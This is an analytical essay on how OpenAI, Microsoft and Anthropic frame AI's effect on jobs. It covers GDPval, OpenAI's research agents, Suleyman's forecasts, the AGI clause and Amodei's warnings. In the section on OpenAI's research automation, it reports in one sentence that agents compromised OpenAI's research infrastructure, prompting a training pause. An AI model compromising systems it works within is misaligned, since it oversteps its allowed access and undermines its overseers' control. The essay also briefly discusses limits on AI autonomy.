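OpenAI's researchers don't interpret that score as a forecast of job losses, though. They present GDPval as a way to see AI's economic relevance before businesses adopt it widely, and they emphasize the savings when an expert supervises the model. Suppose the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough. Her expected time is

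*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is her reviewing time, *w* is the model's win rate and *H* is the time she would need on her own. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the expert, so *M* was between four and five minutes. With *w* at 0.39, the total comes to about 360 minutes, and the expert works only 1.12 times as fast as before. With GPT-4o, she would have been better off ignoring the model.

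In this formula, the time experts spend on review limits the savings. If the model won every time, the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review, and the work would go about 3.6 times as fast. A firm could then do 3.6 times as much work with the same staff or the same work with 28% of them, and the formula doesn't determine which. To save much more, the firm would have to cut back on review. That would be risky with models like GPT-5, since graders judged roughly 3% of its losing answers to be catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud.

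### The economists who left

GDPval measures what AI can do, not how it has affected jobs. OpenAI also employs economists who could study those effects, but Wired reported in late 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. The Wired article, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, relied on four anonymous sources and linked the change to at least two departures. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

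OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* also reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, urged OpenAI to act as a responsible leader and "take agency for outcomes".

It's hard to know how much research OpenAI held back, if any, because all of this coverage goes back to one article with anonymous sources. The company hasn't avoided the subject entirely. GDPval came out around the time Cunningham left and thanks him in its acknowledgments. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use OpenAI's agent Codex and closed with a discussion of "job reorganization, and workforce restructuring". But these papers cover what AI can do and how people use it, and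 neither tries to count lost jobs, so OpenAI could have published both even if it wanted to avoid bad news about employment.

### From drafts to delegation

In the 2025 examples, ChatGPT writes drafts and the worker does everything else. OpenAI now encourages its business customers to hand over more of the work. In its introduction to B2B Signals, a regular measure of how businesses use AI, OpenAI describes leading firms as ones that "move from chat-based assistance to delegated work with agents". An agent is a system that carries out a task with several steps by itself, using other software.

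OpenAI also writes there that these firms are pulling ahead because they use "more intelligence per worker". This may well be augmentation, though a firm can raise its intelligence per worker either by buying more AI or by employing fewer workers.

Other OpenAI pages describe work in which a person still has a role. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* describes an agent that reads a sales team's playbook, customer records and past proposals, then prepares a tailored response "for review". The salesperson no longer writes the response, so in the economists' sense the agent has automated a task. She must still check it, and perhaps check responses from several agents. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week.

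Altman was blunter about the effect on hiring in January 2026, when he told an audience of developers that OpenAI was "planning to dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because it could do "so much more with fewer people". *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) also quotes his warning that companies that don't adopt AI aggressively will lose to "a fully AI company". At the same event, Altman argued that demand would grow for people who can tell computers what to do.

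OpenAI can hire more slowly without firing anyone, and its staff could keep growing for years. But a graduate who wants to work there is about as badly off if OpenAI never creates a job as if it abolishes one. Four months later, Altman told the Sydney conference he was delighted that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected, although his own company was planning to hire fewer people because of AI.

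### An intern by September, a researcher by 2028

OpenAI's most definite plan to automate a job concerns its own researchers. In fall 2025, Pachocki predicted that OpenAI would have AI systems working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. The first milestone is named after an entry-level job, which is a little at odds with the message that AI will augment workers.

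On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, a research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said it was making strong progress toward the March 2028 goal, an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Fortune (2026) called the post an "unusually granular picture" of how far this automation has gone.

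By mid-August, the research organization's agents were running 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one workday. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Agent and human workdays aren't equivalent, since an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful.

OpenAI published a second set of figures on November 18, which added estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help. The table combines the two releases, and its success rates come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

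| Measure | Earlier figure | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours, completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours, completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Daily agent use by the median researcher, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use at the 90th percentile, at list prices | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

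The success rates at least doubled in seven months, but they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably ones they thought an agent could do. They therefore don't show that agents now do 46% of OpenAI's research. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the improvement could come from people choosing tasks better. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

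The spending figures are also rough, because they rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model. Still, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. Even if the agents cost OpenAI much less than list price, spending on them is now a serious alternative to paying another researcher.

OpenAI gives several reasons for automating its research, including cheaper AI and faster progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It promises to slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough, and it paused some training for two weeks in the summer after agents compromised its research infrastructure. The September post contains no similar commitment about jobs. In it, OpenAI insists on human supervision because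 unsupervised AI might be dangerous, and a few people could be enough to provide it.

### Are OpenAI's own researchers being replaced?

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development", and there is decent evidence for this. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what agents produce. In the six months before the September post, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI was also still hiring in some areas. It attributed a 77% rise in safety and alignment work between January and September partly to new hires.

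The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI interviewed its own researchers, who criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their edge in ideas.

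The clearest case of agents taking over human work at OpenAI is modest. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as people asked agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could work on other improvements. Requests in one of the main technical support channels also fell. As far as anyone has reported, the people who used to give this help moved on to more valuable work. This fits the promise to augment workers, and it happened because OpenAI had such work for them to do.

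A survey in the November report shows how hard it is to separate augmentation from replacement. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, that means a team of six with agents is worth about as much as a team of ten without them. It would be equally accurate to say that the agents make each researcher two-thirds more productive or that they do the work of four researchers. Whether OpenAI would keep all ten researchers depends on how much research it wants.

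OpenAI currently wants a great deal of research because it is racing several rivals and almost any extra research might help. It therefore has good reason to keep all ten people and give them agents as well, which makes its researchers close to a best case for the Jevons argument. Most employers of accounting clerks have less use for extra output, because a firm has only one set of books to close each month and gains little from closing it more than once.

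Even at OpenAI, the benefits probably depend on seniority. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. That should suit people who already have good research judgment, much as computers suited the accounting clerks who could solve problems. It is less promising for people who hoped to develop that judgment by spending a few years on well-defined tasks under an experienced researcher, because OpenAI now has software for those tasks.

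## Microsoft's Copilot, its job forecast and the AGI clause

Microsoft, which has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, sells AI to offices under the name Copilot. The name conveys the augmentation message because a plane's copilot helps while the captain stays in command. But a copilot is also qualified to fly the plane, which makes the comparison a little less reassuring.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, usually describes AI as something people use. Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, he said the companies' partnership had given millions of people AI tools, GeekWire reported. Microsoft presented AI at Build, its annual developer conference, as a tool that works alongside professionals, with Copilot as the main example, according to CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction* (2026).

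At the same conference, however, Nadella indicated that AI agents should be treated like human employees, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*. This may only mean giving each agent a login, limited permissions and a manager, which would be sensible security. But a firm hires an employee to do the work rather than to help someone else with it, as a copilot does.

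There is some evidence that people at Microsoft believed in augmentation even when they weren't talking to customers. In early 2018, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, told colleagues by email that he had proposed a collaboration to OpenAI on "extending human intellect with AI — versus beating humans", but hadn't sensed much interest. OpenAI was then training AI to beat the best players of the video game Dota 2, and Horvitz suspected that the aim was to show how AI can "crush humans".

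Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next year anyway. Emails that GeekWire found in the court filings suggest competitive and financial motives. The chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "very, very worried" about Google's lead, and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected Microsoft to make its money mainly from OpenAI's use of its cloud service, Azure. None of the executives GeekWire quotes made augmentation a condition of the investment.

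### "Most of those tasks"

In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that he expected AI to reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". He cited lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people as examples of white-collar workers, and predicted that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes the whole passage.

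Suleyman's forecast was about most white-collar tasks, but some of the coverage inflated it. A Fortune (2026) headline extended it to all white-collar work, and TechSpot wrote that he thought AI would replace most white-collar jobs. The same TechSpot article includes a post in which the Financial Times correctly wrote "tasks".

His actual words were still drastic. If AI fully automates tasks that take up 60% of an accounting department's hours, four people can do the work of ten, and the firm needs 2.5 times as much accounting to keep all ten busy. More generally, if AI takes over a share *s* of the hours, demand has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which is 2 when *s* is a half and 10 when it is nine tenths. The Jevons effect would have to be very fast to produce that much growth in 18 months.

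Suleyman also made two different forecasts in that passage. Human-level performance is about what AI can do, while "fully automated" implies that employers have handed the work over, which usually takes longer. His window runs from February to August 2027, so nobody can say yet that he was wrong. OpenAI's October figures for its research agents make the capability forecast look more plausible than it did in February, but the automation forecast still looks too early.

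In the same interview, Suleyman talked about "professional-grade AGI", which would do almost everything a human professional does. TechSpot reports that Microsoft expects it to win a large share of the business market, so the forecast was partly a sales pitch. It differs from the pitch for Copilot because a customer who buys a system that does almost everything an accountant does might decide to keep fewer accountants.

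Suleyman qualified the forecast in June on The Verge's podcast Decoder. He drew "a very important distinction" between tasks and jobs and said of his February remark, "So that does not mean jobs". According to AIChief, he explained that jobs and roles are made up of tasks. Labor economists use the words the same way, and his February remark was indeed about tasks.

But he also narrowed the forecast. Tech.co's *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* reports that he now expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks, not replace them. CXM gives his examples as drafting emails, making slide decks and routine admin, which "will increasingly become digitised, automated", while complex work that needs judgment stays with people. In February he had predicted human-level performance on most or all professional tasks, which surely included judgments such as whether a client's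 accounts are honest. "Increasingly" also sets no deadline. Windows Central and Tech.co both called this backtracking, which is unfair on the distinction between tasks and jobs but fair on how much work he expected AI to take over.

### Superintelligence with limits

Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that when Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024, the company's deal with OpenAI restricted what he could build. A new deal in October 2025 allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. Nine days later, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took this as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in an expensive race to AGI, although Suleyman rejects "narratives about a race to AGI".

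In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) calls his goal "humanist superintelligence", which he defines as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wants systems designed for particular problems and mostly limited to one domain, such as medicine or energy.

The essay rules out an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" and a system designed to beat all humans at all tasks. Suleyman is especially worried about AI that keeps improving itself, because people would have to keep it under control forever, and he admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer for how to do that. He promises "real restrictions on autonomy" but doesn't specify them, so it isn't clear, for instance, how long an AI could work before a person had to approve its work.

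Suleyman writes that humanist superintelligence "helps support and grow human roles, not take them away". On the website of Microsoft's AI division, he similarly describes AI that "amplifies human potential, not replaces it".

The limits in the essay seem much better suited to keeping AI under control than to keeping people employed. Suleyman's best example of a narrower superintelligence is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of difficult published cases. Human doctors, he writes, "max out at about 20%" and order more expensive tests. He thinks doctors would welcome the support, and many probably would. But most workers also stick to one domain, so an employer wouldn't need a more general system to replace an accountant. Microsoft could sell a separate, well-controlled superintelligence for every profession without breaking any of the essay's safety limits.

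Restricting AI's autonomy should protect more jobs, since somebody has to supervise the system. But one person might be able to supervise a lot of AI, as with OpenAI's automated researcher. Suleyman's February forecast of "fully automated" tasks is therefore compatible with his limits on AI's autonomy. The forecast is harder to reconcile with the promise to grow human roles, and the essay offers no method for keeping that promise.

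### The AGI clause

Microsoft had an unusual reason to care how people defined AGI, because its rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the definition. When the two companies became partners in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". According to Willison's history of the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived. OpenAI's board would decide whether it had arrived, according to The Decoder.

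The contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which copies an item from The Verge, quotes its definition of AGI. The wording is the same as the Charter's, but in the singular. Lawyers for both OpenAI and Microsoft accepted it in a 36-page agreement backed by $1 billion, so it is hard to dismiss as a slogan. The definition also created a strange bargain in which Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once that technology became better than people at most work.

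The Charter's wording suits a mission statement but is much too vague for a contract. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure such a milestone before businesses had adopted the system, or if legal and ethical concerns slowed its adoption. The economic value of many jobs is also hard to measure. If OpenAI had announced that its model outperformed accountants, Microsoft could have disputed the claim by pointing out that employers were still paying accountants.

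OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft could gain by denying it for as long as possible. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

#### The $100 billion test

The companies' 2023 agreement apparently added a financial test for AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That maximum was about $100 billion.

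Under this definition, the systems needed only the *ability* to generate $100 billion in profit, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to earn the money first. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the older test of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. People often leave out both details when they shorten the definition to "AGI means $100 billion in profit".

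The financial test is a poor measure of automation. A company could make $100 billion from advertising with a model that replaces hardly anyone, or build a model that outperforms everyone and make little money because rivals sell the same thing cheaply. The sum is also small compared with the Charter's goal, since workers in the occupations that GDPval covers together earn that much in roughly twelve days.

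The test makes much more sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay what it owed. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which came up at the trial, projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. According to GeekWire, a footnote provided for increases of 20% a year from 2025, which would double the return in about four years. If the AGI test followed investors' entitlements, the threshold for general intelligence would have risen by 20% a year even if the definition of intelligence stayed the same.

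#### The expert panel

By 2025, Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm, and Microsoft withheld it. Nadella had already dismissed companies announcing their own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* connects this remark to the dispute. Nadella had a commercial reason to hold this view, but he also had a point, since OpenAI would have been judging its own progress.

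The October 2025 deal kept the clause but required the panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer decide alone. Microsoft would also lose much less than before if the panel verified one. The table compares the terms that OpenAI (2025) published with those that replaced them six months later.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
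| Exclusivity | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Revenue share that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI still stood to gain financially from AGI under the October terms, because its payments to Microsoft would end once the panel verified it. The panel was a reasonable answer to that conflict of interest, but the companies didn't announce who would sit on it or what criteria it would use, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out. On a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella didn't seem to share a definition of AGI. In February 2026, the companies said the definition hadn't changed, without saying what it was.

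The October terms suggest that by then OpenAI and Microsoft cared more about who would decide whether AGI had been reached than about what AGI was. An accountant could not have learned from the terms whether the companies thought her work would soon be obsolete.

#### Dates instead of AGI

On April 27, 2026, the companies replaced the clause with dates. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", as Microsoft put it, and the announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded from that phrase that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported its removal. The Information reported that the payments are capped at $38 billion.

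The change made good commercial sense. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, which let OpenAI pursue deals with cloud rivals such as Amazon, and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells. Microsoft had also long feared depending on OpenAI. In 2022, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

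Noah Smith reads too much into the removal of the AGI clause when he counts it as a sign that OpenAI is moving away from AGI. A company would have signed the April deal if it thought AGI was close and wanted to settle who owned what before it arrived, or if it thought the word was meaningless and wanted to avoid a lawsuit about it. Six weeks later, OpenAI was still promising everyone a personal AGI, and Microsoft has been free to build its own AGI since October 2025. The removal shows that neither company wanted its income to depend on a definition that both had once accepted.

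Microsoft's deal with OpenAI also affects who profits if AI takes over people's work. The 2019 deal limited Microsoft's gains from AGI by capping investors' returns and ending Microsoft's rights once AGI arrived. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap and left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, and the April deal removed what remained of the cutoff. The cap may never have been much of a limit, though. In 2019, Hood pointed out that it was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic".

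## Anthropic's warnings about job loss

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research before he and six others founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic, where he is chief executive, competes with OpenAI and Microsoft for business customers, but since May 2025 he has publicly warned that products like its own may put many people out of work. His critics mostly accuse him of using these warnings as advertising.

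### Half of entry-level office jobs

Amodei's first long essay on the subject, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), was mostly hopeful. He predicted that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years, and suggested that the economy might grow by 10–20% a year. He treated work as an unsolved problem that might require a fundamental restructuring of the economy. He worried less about meaning, because he thought people could find purpose without being the best in the world at anything.

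Seven months later, Amodei made the forecast that people still quote, telling Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) ran the interview under the headline "A white-collar bloodbath", and people still associate the phrase with him, although it doesn't appear in the remarks Axios quoted. Anthropic's research at the time showed people using AI mainly for augmentation, but Amodei expected companies to shift toward automation in "as little as a couple of years or less".

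This forecast is hard to prove wrong because Amodei said "could" and his time range runs until May 2030. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 and would have to more than double to reach the bottom of his predicted range. He has since described the numbers as "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". He also complained that some people had missed the time range and thought he was claiming that AI was already displacing workers, which he agrees it probably isn't.

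On *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that "without intervention" it was hard to imagine AI having no significant effect on jobs, and that he feared the effect would be broad and come faster than with earlier technologies, as Tech.co's *Anthropic CEO* reports.

### Why AI might not be like the tractor

Amodei set out his reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI. He starts with the mechanization of farming because he accepts that workers have always recovered from new technology before. Better plows made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Seed drills and threshing machines then took over whole parts of the job, which still helped farmers, because when machines do 90% of the work, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Eventually tractors and combine harvesters did nearly everything.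 Farm employment collapsed, and people moved to factories and later to offices.

He wrote that things might go roughly the same way with AI, but that he "would bet pretty strongly against it", partly because AI is improving so quickly. In two years, AI models had gone from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic.

The more important reason is that AI can do many kinds of work. A displaced farmer could take a factory job because tractors couldn't do factory work. But entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so an AI that can do one can probably do the others, and it will also be good at whatever new jobs appear. Amodei therefore calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also highlighted his prediction that, if progress continues at its current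 rate, AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years. That goes further than OpenAI's Charter, which uses the word "most".

He adds that AI seems to be advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, so it may affect people with less intellectual ability in every field at once. They couldn't avoid this by retraining, and he fears they could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

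Amodei also answers the main reassurances. He thinks slow adoption by big companies will "merely buy us time", and that startups may undercut the slow adopters. Economists sometimes point to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize. Amodei replies that if an AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even a tiny cost of dealing with the person could make the trade pointless, and that human wages might be very low even if people and AI did trade.

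Amodei is less sure about jobs that depend on a human touch, which Altman has for years offered as an answer to job loss. He says his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found Claude's bedside manner better than that of the people treating her. One patient's experience is weak evidence, but he is right that such jobs would have to employ nearly everyone to solve the problem.

### The 90% remark

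On May 5, 2026, at an Anthropic event for the financial industry, Amodei shared a stage with JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon and sounded much more cheerful. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and people become about ten times as productive. He mentioned the Jevons argument by name.

In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that Amodei had changed his story, either because new evidence had changed his mind or because warning of a bloodbath had become too damaging while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. In June, Amodei published another essay with a darker forecast, and in July Lichtenberg wrote that Amodei had "reescalated".

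The dates don't fit this zigzag well. The 90% remark describes the second stage of the farming story. When Amodei published that story in January, he presented this stage as temporary. He also repeated the whole story in a Bloomberg interview days before he met Dimon. A photo caption in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) dates the interview to April 30. According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he called the productivity gain from automating 90% of a job "the usual hump" and added, "But eventually it gets close to 100%." Bloomberg didn't release the interview until June, so it looked like part of the re-escalation.

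The optimistic remark and the grim forecast can therefore both be true, because they describe different levels of capability. Amodei has made this point at least twice, but he doesn't seem to have made it on May 5. He did caution then that AI is moving faster than previous technologies and could cause "this big disruption". That warning was about how rough the transition will be, and a banker in the audience could have concluded that the 90% stage would last.

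EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that even at that stage, lawyers might have less legal work to do, and clients might then need fewer lawyers.

In the June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that despite everyone's efforts there is "a decent possibility" of large and lasting job losses, which he thought might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". His reason was that AI broadly replicates human cognition. A footnote gives a different reason, that the pace of AI may overwhelm the Jevons effect and comparative advantage. The footnote's argument is weaker, because only the breadth of AI's abilities can explain lasting job losses. As Amodei wrote in January, speed makes the transition painful but doesn't stop the labor market from eventually recovering.

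His main argument barely changed between January and June, but he became less confident. In January he would have bet strongly against a normal recovery, in April he was "truly uncertain" about the long run, and by June he considered lasting job loss only a decent possibility and gave no percentage or date. When Bloomberg asked whether he still expected half of entry-level office jobs to go, he said he didn't know exactly but described it as "still the same order of concern". The summary of the shorter broadcast in CEOInterviews' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) presents this answer as a renewed forecast of 50%, which is firmer than what he said in the longer version.

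Others at Anthropic sound calmer. In July its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. His forecast and Amodei's can both be right only if most of the job losses come between the middle of 2027 and the spring of 2030.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, gives the public a fairly standard augmentation message. She told ABC News that "the things that make us human" will become more important, Fortune (2026) reported in February. According to Finviz, she also called the number of jobs that AI can do entirely without people "vanishingly small". In another interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Daniela Amodei on AI job displacement*, she said that replacement was a "tiny, tiny, tiny fraction" of what AI was doing and mostly affected overseas customer support jobs, but that this could "absolutely" change.

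She and her brother don't contradict each other, because she was describing the present and he was forecasting the future. But a student who saw only her interviews would get a very different idea of whether to train as an accountant.

### What Anthropic says it wants

Anthropic published an Economic Policy Framework alongside the June essay. In a passage headed "Our values", Anthropic (2026) writes, "We are not seeking job displacement. We are working to prevent or minimize it." It adds that some displacement "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology" and that Anthropic has a responsibility to prepare for and respond to it. It also writes, "There is dignity in work" and "we are on the side of people". Anthropic ends the passage by saying that it takes no satisfaction in contributing to these problems and is "not working to make them more likely".

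The last promise is the hardest to accept because Anthropic is trying to build what Amodei calls powerful AI, which he says would be technologically "enough to do most or all jobs". A company that believes this and builds the system anyway is working on something that makes displacement more likely, even if that isn't the purpose. The promise is true only if somebody else would have built the same thing at about the same time.

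Amodei wrote in January that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. In the framework, Anthropic applies the same reasoning to jobs and warns that a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers to competitors.

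Anthropic's position is coherent given those beliefs. It builds the technology because it thinks someone will build it anyway, warns people about the consequences, and asks governments to prepare. If unemployment reached about 10%, it would support government rules to manage how fast workers are displaced, as long as the rules applied to everyone.

Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic also pushes its customers, whenever it can, to use AI to do more work with the same people instead of the same work with fewer people. In January he was more open about the limits of this, writing that the market would inevitably produce both and that "any competitive AI company will have to serve some of both". He hoped only that steering customers might gain some time.

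Neither the June essay nor the framework includes a figure for how many customers have taken the advice. As far as these documents show, Anthropic would sell the same product at the same price to an accounting firm that listened to the company's suggestions about new services and then used Claude to halve its bookkeeping staff.

Anthropic's own engineers are an early test. Amodei told Bloomberg that AI now writes nearly all of the company's code and that this still makes most of its engineers more productive, but that for some people it may already be "better for the AI to just do the thing". Anthropic needs more staff who combine technical work with talking to customers, though he admitted that not every engineer would suit those jobs. In the January essay he suggested that companies might one day pay employees long after they stop providing economic value in the traditional sense, and said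 Anthropic was considering a range of options for its own staff. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may be able to afford that, but most employers of accounting clerks couldn't.

### Threat, advertisement or warning

Amodei told Axios it was "a very strange set of dynamics" for a company to tell people to worry about where its own technology is going. An accounting clerk who hears "AI could take your job" from someone who sells AI can easily take it as a threat.

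Amodei demands nothing from the workers he warns and says he would rather the job losses didn't happen, so his warning isn't a threat in the usual sense. He argues that workers are "already a little bit better off" for having heard it, but that depends on what they can do about it. A 25-year-old clerk can reconsider her career, while the warning may only make a 58-year-old worry sooner. It is more useful to legislators, who can change unemployment insurance before a crisis, and Amodei mostly addresses it to them.

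But employers also hear these warnings, and to them a forecast that AI will do the work of half their junior staff is a chance to save money. Axios' reporters had talked to scores of chief executives and wrote that every one of them was trying to figure out when AI could displace workers at scale.

Within days of the Axios interview, CNN (2025) charged that Amodei's warnings were advertising, noting that "He is also a salesman". Its writer imagined the head of a soda company announcing that soda-making technology had become good enough to ruin the global economy. People would assume he was lying or had lost touch with reality. The charge is stronger for AI than for soda, because an employer might well buy software that can replace people, but nobody would buy a soda because it could ruin the economy. Amodei gave the Axios interview after a day onstage promoting his latest model's ability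 to write code. A headline in Telecomlive's *Anthropic CEO* gives Anthropic's valuation as the "$900 billion reason" that he keeps talking about lost jobs.

Amodei points to his support for taxes on his own industry. In 2025 he floated a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model would go to the government for redistribution, and said this was obviously not in his economic interest. The tax would cost him money, but not much. Axios suggested that it could eventually raise trillions of dollars. In January, Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps related businesses taking in a combined $3 trillion or so a year. Even a 3% tax on all of that would come to about $90 billion a year, and every competitor would pay the same rate.

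His other proposals are better evidence that he is sincere. In the June essay he called for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's. Someone who only wanted to sell software would have little reason to alarm voters and legislators as well as customers.

Cynics have two theories about Amodei's motives. One is that he predicts job losses because alarm is good for business, and the other is that he softened the prediction in May because alarm had become bad for business. Both could be true, since investors and regulators want to hear different things. But if frightening and reassuring statements both count as evidence of self-interest, we can't determine his motives from his statements.

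Amodei's forecast matters more than his motive for making it, and it could be right even if it serves Anthropic's commercial interests. He tells skeptics to ask themselves, "what if they're right?" That possibility is a good reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence that he is right. Employment data would be better evidence, and Anthropic's own economists have so far found little effect there beyond weaker hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

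In the June essay, Amodei also rejected the popular industry view that AI has a PR problem and needs "better marketing". He wrote that people are worried because they correctly see that the risks are real. Altman came close to the view Amodei rejected when he complained in August about how the industry explains itself.

### Jensen Huang's objections

Amodei's most persistent critic is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says (Fortune, 2025). He complained that Amodei makes AI sound too dangerous for anyone but Anthropic to build, and said that anyone who wants safe AI should develop it in the open (The Decoder, *Nvidia's Huang disputes Anthropic CEO's claim*). On a podcast the next month, Amodei vehemently denied Huang's account of his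 views (Fortune, 2025).

The accusation that Amodei wants to persuade a government to keep his rivals out has little to do with job loss, because an accountant who loses her job to AI is no better off if the AI came from a responsible company. Warnings about biological weapons would serve that aim better.

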